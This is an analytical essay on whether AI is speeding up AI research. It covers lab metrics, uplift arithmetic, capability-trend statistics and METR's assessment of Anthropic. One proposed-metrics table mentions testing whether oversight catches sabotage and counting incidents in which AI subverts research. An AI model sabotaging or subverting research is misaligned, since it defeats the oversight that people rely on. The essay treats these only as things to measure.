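In November 2026 OpenAI gave a publicly released model its High rating for AI self-improvement for the first time. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes the tests for this rating. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the verdict that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold but the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Five tests informed the rating. In one, the model had to find out why research experiments had failed, and in another it had to write faster kernels for an OpenAI chip. The others were a NanoGPT task, a version of PostTrainBench and a set of machine-learning competitions.

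Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes the category as the ability to contribute to improving AI systems. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI set the High level at roughly the effect of giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. A company could reach that level and still have to wait for chips. Mowshowitz notes that Astra and Sol scored very close to each other on OpenAI's version of the ECI, so a model can pass the threshold without being much more capable overall.

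### Research decisions and results

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to measure whether people or AI lead the company's AI research and development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1% of this work in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Whether AI has passed that threshold depends on how the share is measured. Half of the tasks might take up a tenth of the time, or include none of the most important decisions. At OpenAI, agents were contributing to more stages of research by August, but they rarely did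 high-level planning.

Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had chosen a direction that turned out to be a detour. Each model saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's proposal 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

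Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher could have done better. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If we take the 64% and 20% win rates at face value, Claude would win more than half of all decisions only if the researcher could have done better in over two-thirds of them. If that were true of one in ten, Claude would win about 24%. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence that Claude's judgement was improving, because both models were tested on the same moments.

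The best evidence would be research results. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for roughly $18,000, and designed all the experiments themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

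### Why uplift overstates the speed-up of research

People use AI most on the tasks it does well, so the measured speed-up depends on which tasks are included. Suppose a researcher used to spend 10 hours a week on coding and 30 on everything else. AI makes coding ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. The same work now takes 31 hours instead of 40, so the overall speed-up is about 1.3 times.

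But the researcher keeps working after 31 hours. Now that coding takes so little time, it is worth doing more of it, so the researcher spends 20 hours on coding and 20 on everything else. Without AI, that week's output would have taken 220 hours, which looks like an uplift of 5.5. Both numbers are correct, but much of the extra work must have been worth less than the old work, or the researcher would have made time for it before.

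Anthropic reports, for example, that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The fixes were useful, but they didn't bring the next model forward by four years.

As AI speeds up some parts of research, the parts it can't speed up take a growing share of the time. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew, and that its staff had far more new ideas and projects than they could pursue. It uses Claude to review code automatically, and this review would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past incidents on its website.

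Staff time is also only one input to research, and making people more productive doesn't give a laboratory more chips.

### From uplift to pace

A rough calculation can convert uplift into an effect on the pace of research. Suppose staff time makes up a third of research effort, in line with the older estimate of researchers' pay as a share of development costs, and computing power makes up the rest. Suppose also that AI makes staff four times as productive.

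If the two parts can't substitute for each other, they work like the coding and experiments in the earlier bottleneck example. A project with one month of staff work and two months of computation now takes two and a quarter months instead of three:

speed-up = 1 / (2/3 + (1/3)/4) = 1.33

The more optimistic assumption is a Cobb–Douglas function, which economists use when plenty of one input can partly make up for a shortage of another. It raises each input to a power equal to its share of the cost:

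research effort = staff^(1/3) × computing power^(2/3)

Quadrupling staff then multiplies effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.59. A fourfold uplift therefore speeds up research by between a third and three-fifths.

Better algorithms are only one source of capability growth, because laboratories also train models with more chips. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If laboratories' training runs have grown about as fast as that supply, algorithms have supplied roughly half of the growth. The pace is then

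pace = ½ + ½ × speed-up of algorithmic progress

If algorithmic progress becomes 1.59 times as fast, overall progress becomes about 1.3 times as fast. For overall progress to double in speed, algorithmic progress would have to become three times as fast. The table shows the results for other levels of uplift.

| Uplift for staff | Research speed, no substitution | Pace, no substitution | Research speed, Cobb–Douglas | Pace, Cobb–Douglas |
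|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| 4 times | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.59 | 1.29 |
| 10 times | 1.43 | 1.21 | 2.15 | 1.58 |
| 27 times | 1.47 | 1.24 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 1.25 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Under the Cobb–Douglas function, doubling the pace requires a 27-fold uplift. Without substitution, doubling is impossible because computation alone takes two-thirds of the original time. So if the pace at Anthropic did roughly double, as METR estimated, either AI did more than make staff more productive or something else contributed.

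AI could also speed up research by designing better experiments. If this made each unit of computing power twice as useful, research effort would rise by a factor of 2^(2/3) under the Cobb–Douglas function, or about 1.59, the same factor as the fourfold uplift gives. With both effects, research would be about 2.5 times as fast and the pace would be about 1.8. Jaffe and Sherburn measured savings in computation in TasteVal, so this possibility is not only theoretical.

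Other changes to the calculation would lower the result. It assumes that 59% more research effort brings 59% more progress. If researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so that λ in the research equation is 0.7, the gain is only 38% and the pace falls to about 1.2. A forecaster should also measure the change in uplift over the same period as the pace. If AI already made staff 1.5 times as productive in the earlier period, a fourfold uplift now is only a 2.7-fold increase, which gives a pace of about 1.2 under the Cobb–Douglas function.

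The assumption that algorithms supply half of growth may also be wrong. One of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If so, algorithms supply about two-thirds of growth, and the fourfold uplift raises the overall pace to about 1.4 times the original. Doubling the original pace would require algorithmic progress to become two and a half times as fast.

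### Automation that only keeps the old pace

A laboratory may need more AI help every year just to keep progressing at the same rate. Suppose its algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and each tripling makes further progress three times as hard. Research effort must then also triple each year to keep up that pace. If new staff and chips only double it, AI has to supply the remaining factor of 1.5 each year.

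With staff time at a third of research effort under the Cobb–Douglas function, uplift has to grow by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4, every year, reaching 3.4 after one year, 11 after two and 38 after three. If this laboratory's staff correctly reported a fourfold uplift at the end of the first year, AI would have transformed their work, but progress would be only about 6% faster than before. If uplift then stayed at four, growth would slow the following year.

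During those three years, every measure of automation would rise while the pace stayed the same. Until recently, most leading laboratories probably weren't in this position, because their outside inputs were growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the laboratories' total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the supply of chips grew faster. This problem becomes more likely if a shortage of power or money slows that growth.

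Anthropic argues that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never developed good research judgement, because each person would direct far more work. This is a good reason to expect higher output, but measuring how much work people delegate can't show whether the growth rate would keep rising.

### How far the measures separate the three futures

The table gives rough, made-up probabilities of each observation in the three futures. The exact numbers matter less than the ratios between the columns.

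| Observation | Fading acceleration | Lasting faster growth | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes over 80% of merged code | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Engineers merge eight times as many lines | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| Staff report a fourfold uplift | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| A controlled trial finds that AI doubles coding speed (hypothetical) | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Agents log three times as much work as people | 60% | 70% | 80% |
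| A model gets OpenAI's High rating | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| The share of research that AI leads rises from 1% to 26% in six months | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Each unit of research computation brings larger gains in three successive generations (hypothetical) | 15% | 15% | 60% |

AI's share of the code barely helps forecasters distinguish self-sustaining acceleration from fading acceleration. Its likelihood ratio between the two is 95/90, or about 1.06, because AI would write most of the code in either case. A fourfold uplift has a ratio of 1.25, since a strong feedback loop needs a large uplift but a large uplift can easily occur with a weak loop. A controlled trial has the same ratio in the table. It would measure uplift more reliably, but uplift would be no better at distinguishing the two outcomes.

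The rapid rise in the share of research that AI leads is somewhat stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 1.7. People would become the bottleneck unless AI took over more kinds of work, and some accelerations would fade because AI couldn't do that. The ratio is only 1.25 between self-sustaining acceleration and lasting faster growth. Rising gains per unit of computation would have a ratio of 4 against either alternative, because they would show that research was becoming more productive faster than the problems were getting harder.

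Most of the six observations already made reflect the same fact, that models have become very good at software work. Multiplying their ratios, which gives nearly 4 in favour of self-sustaining over fading acceleration, would therefore be a mistake. Using only the largest ratio, 1.7, is easier to defend.

### Figures that laboratories could publish

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Several are about oversight, meaning people's ability to understand and control automated research, because their paper is as much about safety as about speed.

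| Kind of metric | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; comparisons with people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given performance |
| Surveys | Staff estimates of AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers divide their time; defects in AI's work; incidents in which AI subverts research |
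| Organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; how computing power is divided among activities; computing power's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

The most useful of these measures for forecasting the pace of progress is the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, because it measures progress directly. Chan and colleagues point out that it doesn't identify the cause, since better data or larger training runs could also produce the fall. It can also miss a plateau, because the computation needed to score 50% might fall every year while the best achievable score stayed at 75%.

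Data on how researchers divide their time would help with the bottleneck problem. If they moved from writing code to checking AI's work, and the checking took ever longer, a forecaster would know that uplift in coding was becoming less relevant. The number of researchers is harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so a laboratory might keep hiring while AI took over most of its tasks.

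Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures that would fit directly into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration: the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside laboratories, the share of research spending that goes to each input, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Even two or three years of these figures would be more useful than another survey of uplift.

AI companies have reasons to keep these figures private. Spending by activity could reveal a company's strategy, and Sarma and colleagues add that companies worry about competitors, regulators and their reputations. No company wants to disclose first, so Sarma and colleagues suggest that the industry or governments agree on common measures. Chan and colleagues would let companies report the most sensitive figures confidentially, and governments could perhaps publish industry-wide totals.

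In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI says it decided to publish its progress over time in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, despite the competitive risk. Forecasters could use these figures to look for a change in the pace of progress, but the figures wouldn't show how much of the change came from AI.

Outsiders may also get a chance to check internal figures. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce began working inside the company in November. Their stated task is to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so OpenAI would have to expand that task before they could audit research productivity.

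## Detecting a change of pace in the capability record

Outsiders can't audit research inside a laboratory, but they can follow the capability scores of the models it releases. If AI is speeding up research substantially, those scores should eventually rise faster than before. But the scores are noisy and a new leading model appears only every month or two, so forecasters can easily mistake noise for acceleration or miss a real change of pace.

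### Fitting one line or two

Suppose a forecaster plots each leading model's score against its release date and suspects that the trend has changed. In the standard test, the forecaster first fits one straight line to all the points, then fits two lines that meet at a chosen date, the break, and can have different slopes.

Two lines nearly always fit better than one, even if the trend never changed, because the extra slope can bend towards random errors. The forecaster therefore has to check whether the fit improves by more than luck would explain. The usual measure is

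F = (S₁ − S₂) / (S₂ / (*n* − 3))

S₁ is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the single line, and S₂ is the same sum for the two lines. *n* is the number of models, and 3 is the number of quantities the two-line fit estimates (a starting level and two slopes). With 20 models, an S₁ of 60 and an S₂ of 40, F is 20 / (40/17), or 8.5. If the trend were steady and the forecaster had picked the date in advance, F would exceed 4.5 only 5% of the time, so 8.5 would be strong evidence of a change.

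Forecasters rarely choose the date of a possible break in advance. They notice a bend and test for it there, or they test every month and keep the strongest result. With 12 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The real figure is lower because neighbouring dates share most of their data, but still well above 5%. Forecasters can correct for this by simulating thousands of steady trends with the same scatter, finding the strongest break in each, and setting the threshold at the F value that only 5% of those breaks exceed. In the textbook case of a large sample and one changing coefficient, this raises the threshold from about 4 to nearly 9, so an F of 8.5 would be borderline.

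Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims about acceleration need an interval scale, on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same difference in temperature. No measure of AI capability is known to have this property. Lewis is right in principle, because stretching the axis can straighten any smooth rising curve. But to remove a bend, the stretching would have to start at exactly the scores that models had reached when the bend appeared. If two measures built in different ways bend at about the same time, a fault in both scales is a less likely explanation.

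### How long a change takes to show

Suppose ECI scores have been rising 15 points a year and a typical model lies 1.5 points above or below the trend. The uncertainty in a slope measured from new models is

standard error = scatter / √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average)

Four models spread evenly over six months are 3, 1, 1 and 3 months from their average date. In years, the squares of those distances add up to 0.139, so the standard error is 1.5/√0.139, or about 4 points a year. Eight models spread over a full year reduce it to about 1.6. The table shows various changes of pace in standard errors.

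| New data | Standard error, points a year | Pace doubles, to 30 | Pace rises by half, to 22.5 | Pace rises by a fifth, to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 models in 6 months | 4.0 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 8 models in a year | 1.6 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 12 models in 18 months | 0.9 | 16 | 8.2 | 3.3 |
| 16 models in two years | 0.6 | 25 | 12 | 4.9 |

A change of two standard errors is usually enough to conclude that the pace has changed if the forecaster chose the date in advance. If not, the change should be about three standard errors. A doubling of the pace would probably show after six months and would be unmistakable after a year, but a rise of a fifth would still be doubtful after a year. More models don't help much unless they also cover more time. Eight models in six months would leave an error of 3.2 points, twice the error with eight models in a year.

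Even if the true rate stayed at 15, about a third of half-yearly readings would come out below 11 or above 19. A commentator who recalculated the trend every six months would therefore keep announcing slowdowns and accelerations that hadn't happened.

The table is somewhat optimistic. It treats the old slope as known exactly, but estimating the slope from the previous two years would lower the 1.9 in the right-hand column to 1.7. It also treats the models' errors as independent, but models from the same family probably tend to err in the same direction.

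It takes longer to distinguish a lasting rise in the growth rate from self-sustaining acceleration, because the forecaster has to compare two new slopes. Suppose growth rises to 30 points in one year and 36 in the next. The standard error of the difference between the two years is 2.3 points, so the rise of 6 points is 2.6 standard errors. The rise between successive half-years would be only about one standard error. An observer could therefore be confident within a year that the pace had doubled, but would need another year to find out whether it was still rising.

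### The public record

Epoch AI has found one clear change of pace in its index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, reports that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 8. With the scatter assumed above and 20 months of data on each side of the break, a change of 7 points a year is about six standard errors, which is still clearly significant after allowing for the search for a break. The break date is less certain, because the reasoning models that Epoch credits with the change didn't appear until OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024.

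This bend comes too early to tell forecasters much about AI doing AI research, since there was little sign that AI was speeding up engineers even in early 2025. A second bend in late 2025 or 2026 would be more relevant, but the public index doesn't have an obvious one. A later Epoch page, with data to 1 September 2026, gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. If each score could be off by 1.5 points, the true rate was probably between 12 and 20 points a year. That range rules out a doubling of the pace for public models over that year, but not a 20% increase.

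METR's time horizon has a longer history. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which includes trends fitted from different starting years.

| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
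|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

These figures are consistent with continuous acceleration, but a single increase in pace could also produce them, because each later start date leaves out more of the slow years. The fits also share their most recent data, so they aren't independent. In March METR corrected an error that had inflated recent horizons by up to a quarter. If the correction cut the newest model's horizon by a fifth and left the oldest model's unchanged, the doubling time since 2024 would lengthen only from 89 days to about 93.

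On 20 November METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is somewhat longer than the 89 days in the January fit from 2024, but the tasks had changed in the meantime, so the figures show neither a slowdown nor a further speed-up.

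The ECI and the time horizon agree fairly well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a technology writer who doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. By this rule, 15 points a year means three doublings a year, or one every four months, which is about what METR and others measure directly. The agreement is weaker evidence if the two measures draw on similar tasks, but it still makes an undetected change of pace in only one of them less likely. On both measures, the public record since 2024 looks like fast and roughly steady growth.

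### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A time horizon is only as good as the longest tasks behind it. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. To see why, we need the curve that METR fits to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is about 11 times as long as its 80% horizon, which implies a gentle slope, with β about 0.58.

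Suppose a test has 20 eight-hour tasks and none longer. With that slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon should solve about 12 of them, one with a 32-hour horizon about 14, and one with a 64-hour horizon about 15. Luck would typically move each count by two. A fourfold difference in horizon therefore changes the count by only three or four tasks, and a single faulty task could shift the estimated horizon by many hours.

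*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that range are nearly four doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. An apparent acceleration near the top of the scale may therefore come from the shortage of long tasks. The shortage can also hide an acceleration, because a model that already solves every task can't score any higher when it improves.

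Adding longer tasks raises the ceiling, but it also requires knowing how long those tasks take people. Timing experts over a week is expensive, and Faisal describes the added tasks' lengths as estimates. If a task that METR counts as five days' work really takes three, the horizon is overstated by a factor of 1.7. At the latest doubling time, that error equals two to three months of progress.

Ceilings affect ordinary benchmarks too. A score that goes from 90% to 95% looks like a small gain, although the model has halved its errors. The ECI partly avoids this problem by giving harder benchmarks more influence on the scores of strong models, but this works only while hard enough benchmarks exist.

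### A forecast of a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that growth in METR's horizon might be about to stop, while most other readers of the data were debating how fast it was growing. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of METR's 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes per month stops rising, was 6 June 2025, which had already passed. Bloom and colleagues had earlier fitted an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

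They also proposed an explanation in which a horizon is the product of two abilities, one from basic training and one from training in reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. As the first levels off, the second takes over, so the horizon can appear to grow exponentially for years. They proved that a product of many such curves keeps growing until the last component passes its inflection point, then flattens. When they fitted the two-part model to METR's data, the inflection point for basic training fell in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. The model's projection stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, then levelled off. They said that only another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning could prevent the slowdown.

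The evidence for the plateau was that the single S-curve fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. If the horizons are in minutes, as the size of the numbers suggests, the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes. But the S-curve has three adjustable quantities and the exponential has two, and Ge and colleagues tested both on the data they had used for fitting. They acknowledge this, and also that the comparison is unfair because METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon while they fitted the horizon itself.

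Fitting a curve to time horizons in minutes rather than on a logarithmic scale has a large effect on the result. A curve that misses a three-hour horizon by 20% is off by 36 minutes, while one that misses a five-minute horizon by 100% is off by only 5 minutes. Once the errors are squared, the first counts about 50 times as much, even though it is smaller in relative terms. The last few models therefore almost entirely determine a fit in minutes, and the curve can bend freely to follow them. A fit on a logarithmic scale gives every model about equal weight.

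More generally, the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. When a logistic curve (the kind used here) has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential it started on, and its growth rate has fallen by only a tenth. No one could detect that when horizons are uncertain by a factor of two or more. Even on the ECI, which has less scatter, a tenth of the growth rate is 1.5 points a year, less than the standard error from a year of data. When the curve reaches half its ceiling, it is at half the exponential's value, and the bend becomes visible. Before then, the estimated ceiling mostly reflects random errors in the latest points.

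The estimated horizons of later models exceeded the forecast. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR had put the leading models of mid-2025 at roughly one and a half to two hours, so the ceiling of the single S-curve must have been around three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest model in the data, and its estimated horizon was already nearly five hours. One such estimate proves little because the margins of error are wide, but for Opus 4.6, released in the month the paper appeared, even the bottom of the range was 5 hours.

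The two-part version allowed more growth, but not enough. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, it would have reached about five hours by July 2026. The reasoning component was then halfway up its curve, so the horizon could perhaps have doubled once more before flattening, to about ten hours, or a quarter of a working week. The models of 2026 exceeded both this forecast and METR's original exponential.

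Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were. They didn't claim that their own forecast was rigorous, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Their dates were wrong, but their idea that progress comes from a series of separate technologies could still be right, since nothing guarantees another one when gains from reasoning run out. However, a forecaster can always credit further growth to a new technology. Unless someone says in advance how to recognise one, forecasters can't use the model to predict when growth will stop, and no run of good results could count as evidence against it.

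### How early an ideal observer could tell

Better data would help, but chance also limits how early anyone could recognise a self-sustaining acceleration. Li and colleagues calculate this limit for an observer with much better information than any real forecaster has. In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies capability by the same amount. The average wait between improvements stays constant if progress is steady, but each improvement shortens it if progress is accelerating. The observer watches a fixed number of improvements, then decides once which process produced them.

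The calculation uses the illustrative values from the research equation, with an *r* of about 1.39 and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months. The table gives the number of improvements the observer must see to have at most a 5% chance of error in either direction. "Time left" is the time until the model reaches infinity.

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Total gain by then | Average wait for the verdict | Average time left | Share of the expected time left |
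|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months | 33% |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months | 9% |
| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 0.3 months | 1% |

If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs nine of them to decide whether the pace has changed. By then, only about 9% of the expected time remains, and improvements would already be arriving 11 times as fast as at the start. The observer needs this many because the waits between improvements are so irregular that a few short ones in a row are weak evidence. Smaller improvements provide more waits, so the irregularity averages out. If each improvement raises capability by 1%, the observer can decide before capability has quadrupled, with 60% of the expected time left.

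The early waits between improvements provide almost no evidence in any case, because the two processes hardly differ at first. The difference grows with each improvement, so the total evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number observed, and doubling that number gives about eight times as much evidence.

How much warning to expect therefore depends on whether AI progress consists of many small steps or a few large ones. Li and colleagues treat this as unknown. The NanoGPT speedrun offers a hint, since its 82 records together cut the training time more than twentyfold, an average of about 4% each. If AI research as a whole were like that, it would fall between the top two rows of the table. But a few discoveries, such as the transformer and reasoning models, mattered far more than the rest, and such large steps make an acceleration hard to recognise.

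The observer knows that any acceleration starts when the record does, knows the earlier pace and how much each improvement would shorten the next wait, and sees every improvement on the day it happens. Real forecasters have none of these advantages. If the earlier pace is unknown, Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that the observer needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. With 1% improvements, that would reduce the share of time left from 60% to about 45%. If the strength of the acceleration is unknown, no fixed number of observations is enough, because a weak enough acceleration can look like steady growth over any given number of observations. A forecaster therefore has to decide first how strong an acceleration would need to be to matter.

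Li and colleagues do not cover the case forecasters face, in which growth is steady for years and then accelerates at an unknown date. They also warn against applying their error rates to someone who checks again after every improvement, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. Their limit holds only for people who can see only the arrival of improvements, whereas a laboratory could also track its gains per unit of research computation.

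### A higher level or a faster rate

In September 2026, before METR had reported on Anthropic, Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepted that AI was helping to improve AI but saw no runaway acceleration in the public data. Models had reached a higher level of capability but were not improving any faster. Naam also estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues implies a shortfall of only a factor of 1.7. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes the rest of the case, which is that AI could still automate only short pieces of research and that diminishing returns would make each further gain take more resources.

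A one-time jump and a faster rate of progress can look alike over a short period. Suppose the old trend is 15 points a year and four new models appear over six months. If the pace has doubled, they should lie 0, 2.5, 5 and 7.5 points above the old trend, whereas after a single jump of 3.75 points, all four should lie 3.75 points above it. The average gap is the same in both cases, so checking only whether new models beat the old trend can't distinguish them. The forecaster has to check whether the gap keeps widening, and with a scatter of 1.5 points, six months is barely long enough to tell.

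The evidence from public frontier models favored Naam's view. Epoch's figures to September 2026 are hard to reconcile with a year of doubled growth, and METR's November update doesn't show the doubling time getting shorter. But this is evidence only against a large change. A 20% increase in the pace could easily have gone unnoticed, as could a doubling of the pace that began in the summer.

A single company can also speed up while the frontier advances at the same pace as before. In the November essay, Naam accepts that Anthropic accelerated but attributes much of this to catching up. If a company starts the year six points behind the frontier and ends it level, and the frontier rises 15 points, the company's own models improve by 21 points, or 1.4 times the frontier's pace. Catching up can't explain growth that continues at the higher rate once the company is in the lead. Any measured acceleration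 also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. Infobae reports that METR thought growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

Naam's other evidence comes from real work that staff at Google and OpenAI gave to AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google, and 16 minutes at OpenAI after Naam adjusted for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI were 41 and 33 times as long. A constant ratio wouldn't affect the pace, but Naam says the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. Five months is a short record, though, and the staff's choice of tasks may partly explain the slower rise. People tend to hand over harder work as models improve, so the success rate on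 16-minute tasks could stay flat while the tasks themselves got more difficult.

The main reply to Naam is that companies use their best models before they release them, if they release them at all. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that three of Anthropic's unreleased models outscored every public one. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate of the company's pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

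A release delay hides more when it is growing. If the public always sees models six months late, the public record has the same slope as the internal one, and any change of pace appears six months later. Suppose instead that internal progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year while the delay grows from two months to eight. During that year the public sees only six months of internal progress, which is 15 points, so the public record continues at the old rate and shows none of the acceleration. Delays probably did grow in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic held back its newest models, so steady public scores had become weaker evidence of steady progress than before.

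Mixing release dates with end-of-training dates can create the opposite error. If a forecaster dates older models by their release and newer ones by the end of training, three months before release, the newer models look almost four points better for their date. Over one year, a steady gain of 15 points would then look like nearly 19. A fair comparison needs the same kind of date for every model, and only the companies know when their older models finished training.

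## Whether AI caused the acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR internal scores and training dates that outsiders don't have, and METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying them. Its report of 5 November makes two easily confused claims: that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they used to, and that AI caused most of the speedup. Benchmark scores support the first claim, but the second is a judgement about causes, and most of the evidence for it is secret.

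### What METR saw

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, which it did mostly to analyse data.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what Anthropic showed it. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training computation, and historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and its use of chips and training data. METR also saw headcounts, records crediting advances to particular staff, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. It interviewed about 15 key people, but the agreed scope excluded especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information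 in a few cases. METR also relied partly on the work of two Anthropic researchers, who spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for the project.

METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. In its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

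### The size of the acceleration and AI's share of it

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The new trend is about 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15.

Overall, METR concludes a little more loosely that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. METR's staff disagreed, though most of those on the project accepted the figure of two. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

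The second claim is that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. METR calls this a guess with substantial uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and the pace with AI's contribution alone is

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

So progress would have become about 1.7 times as fast if nothing but AI had changed. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

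| Measured pace | AI caused half | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

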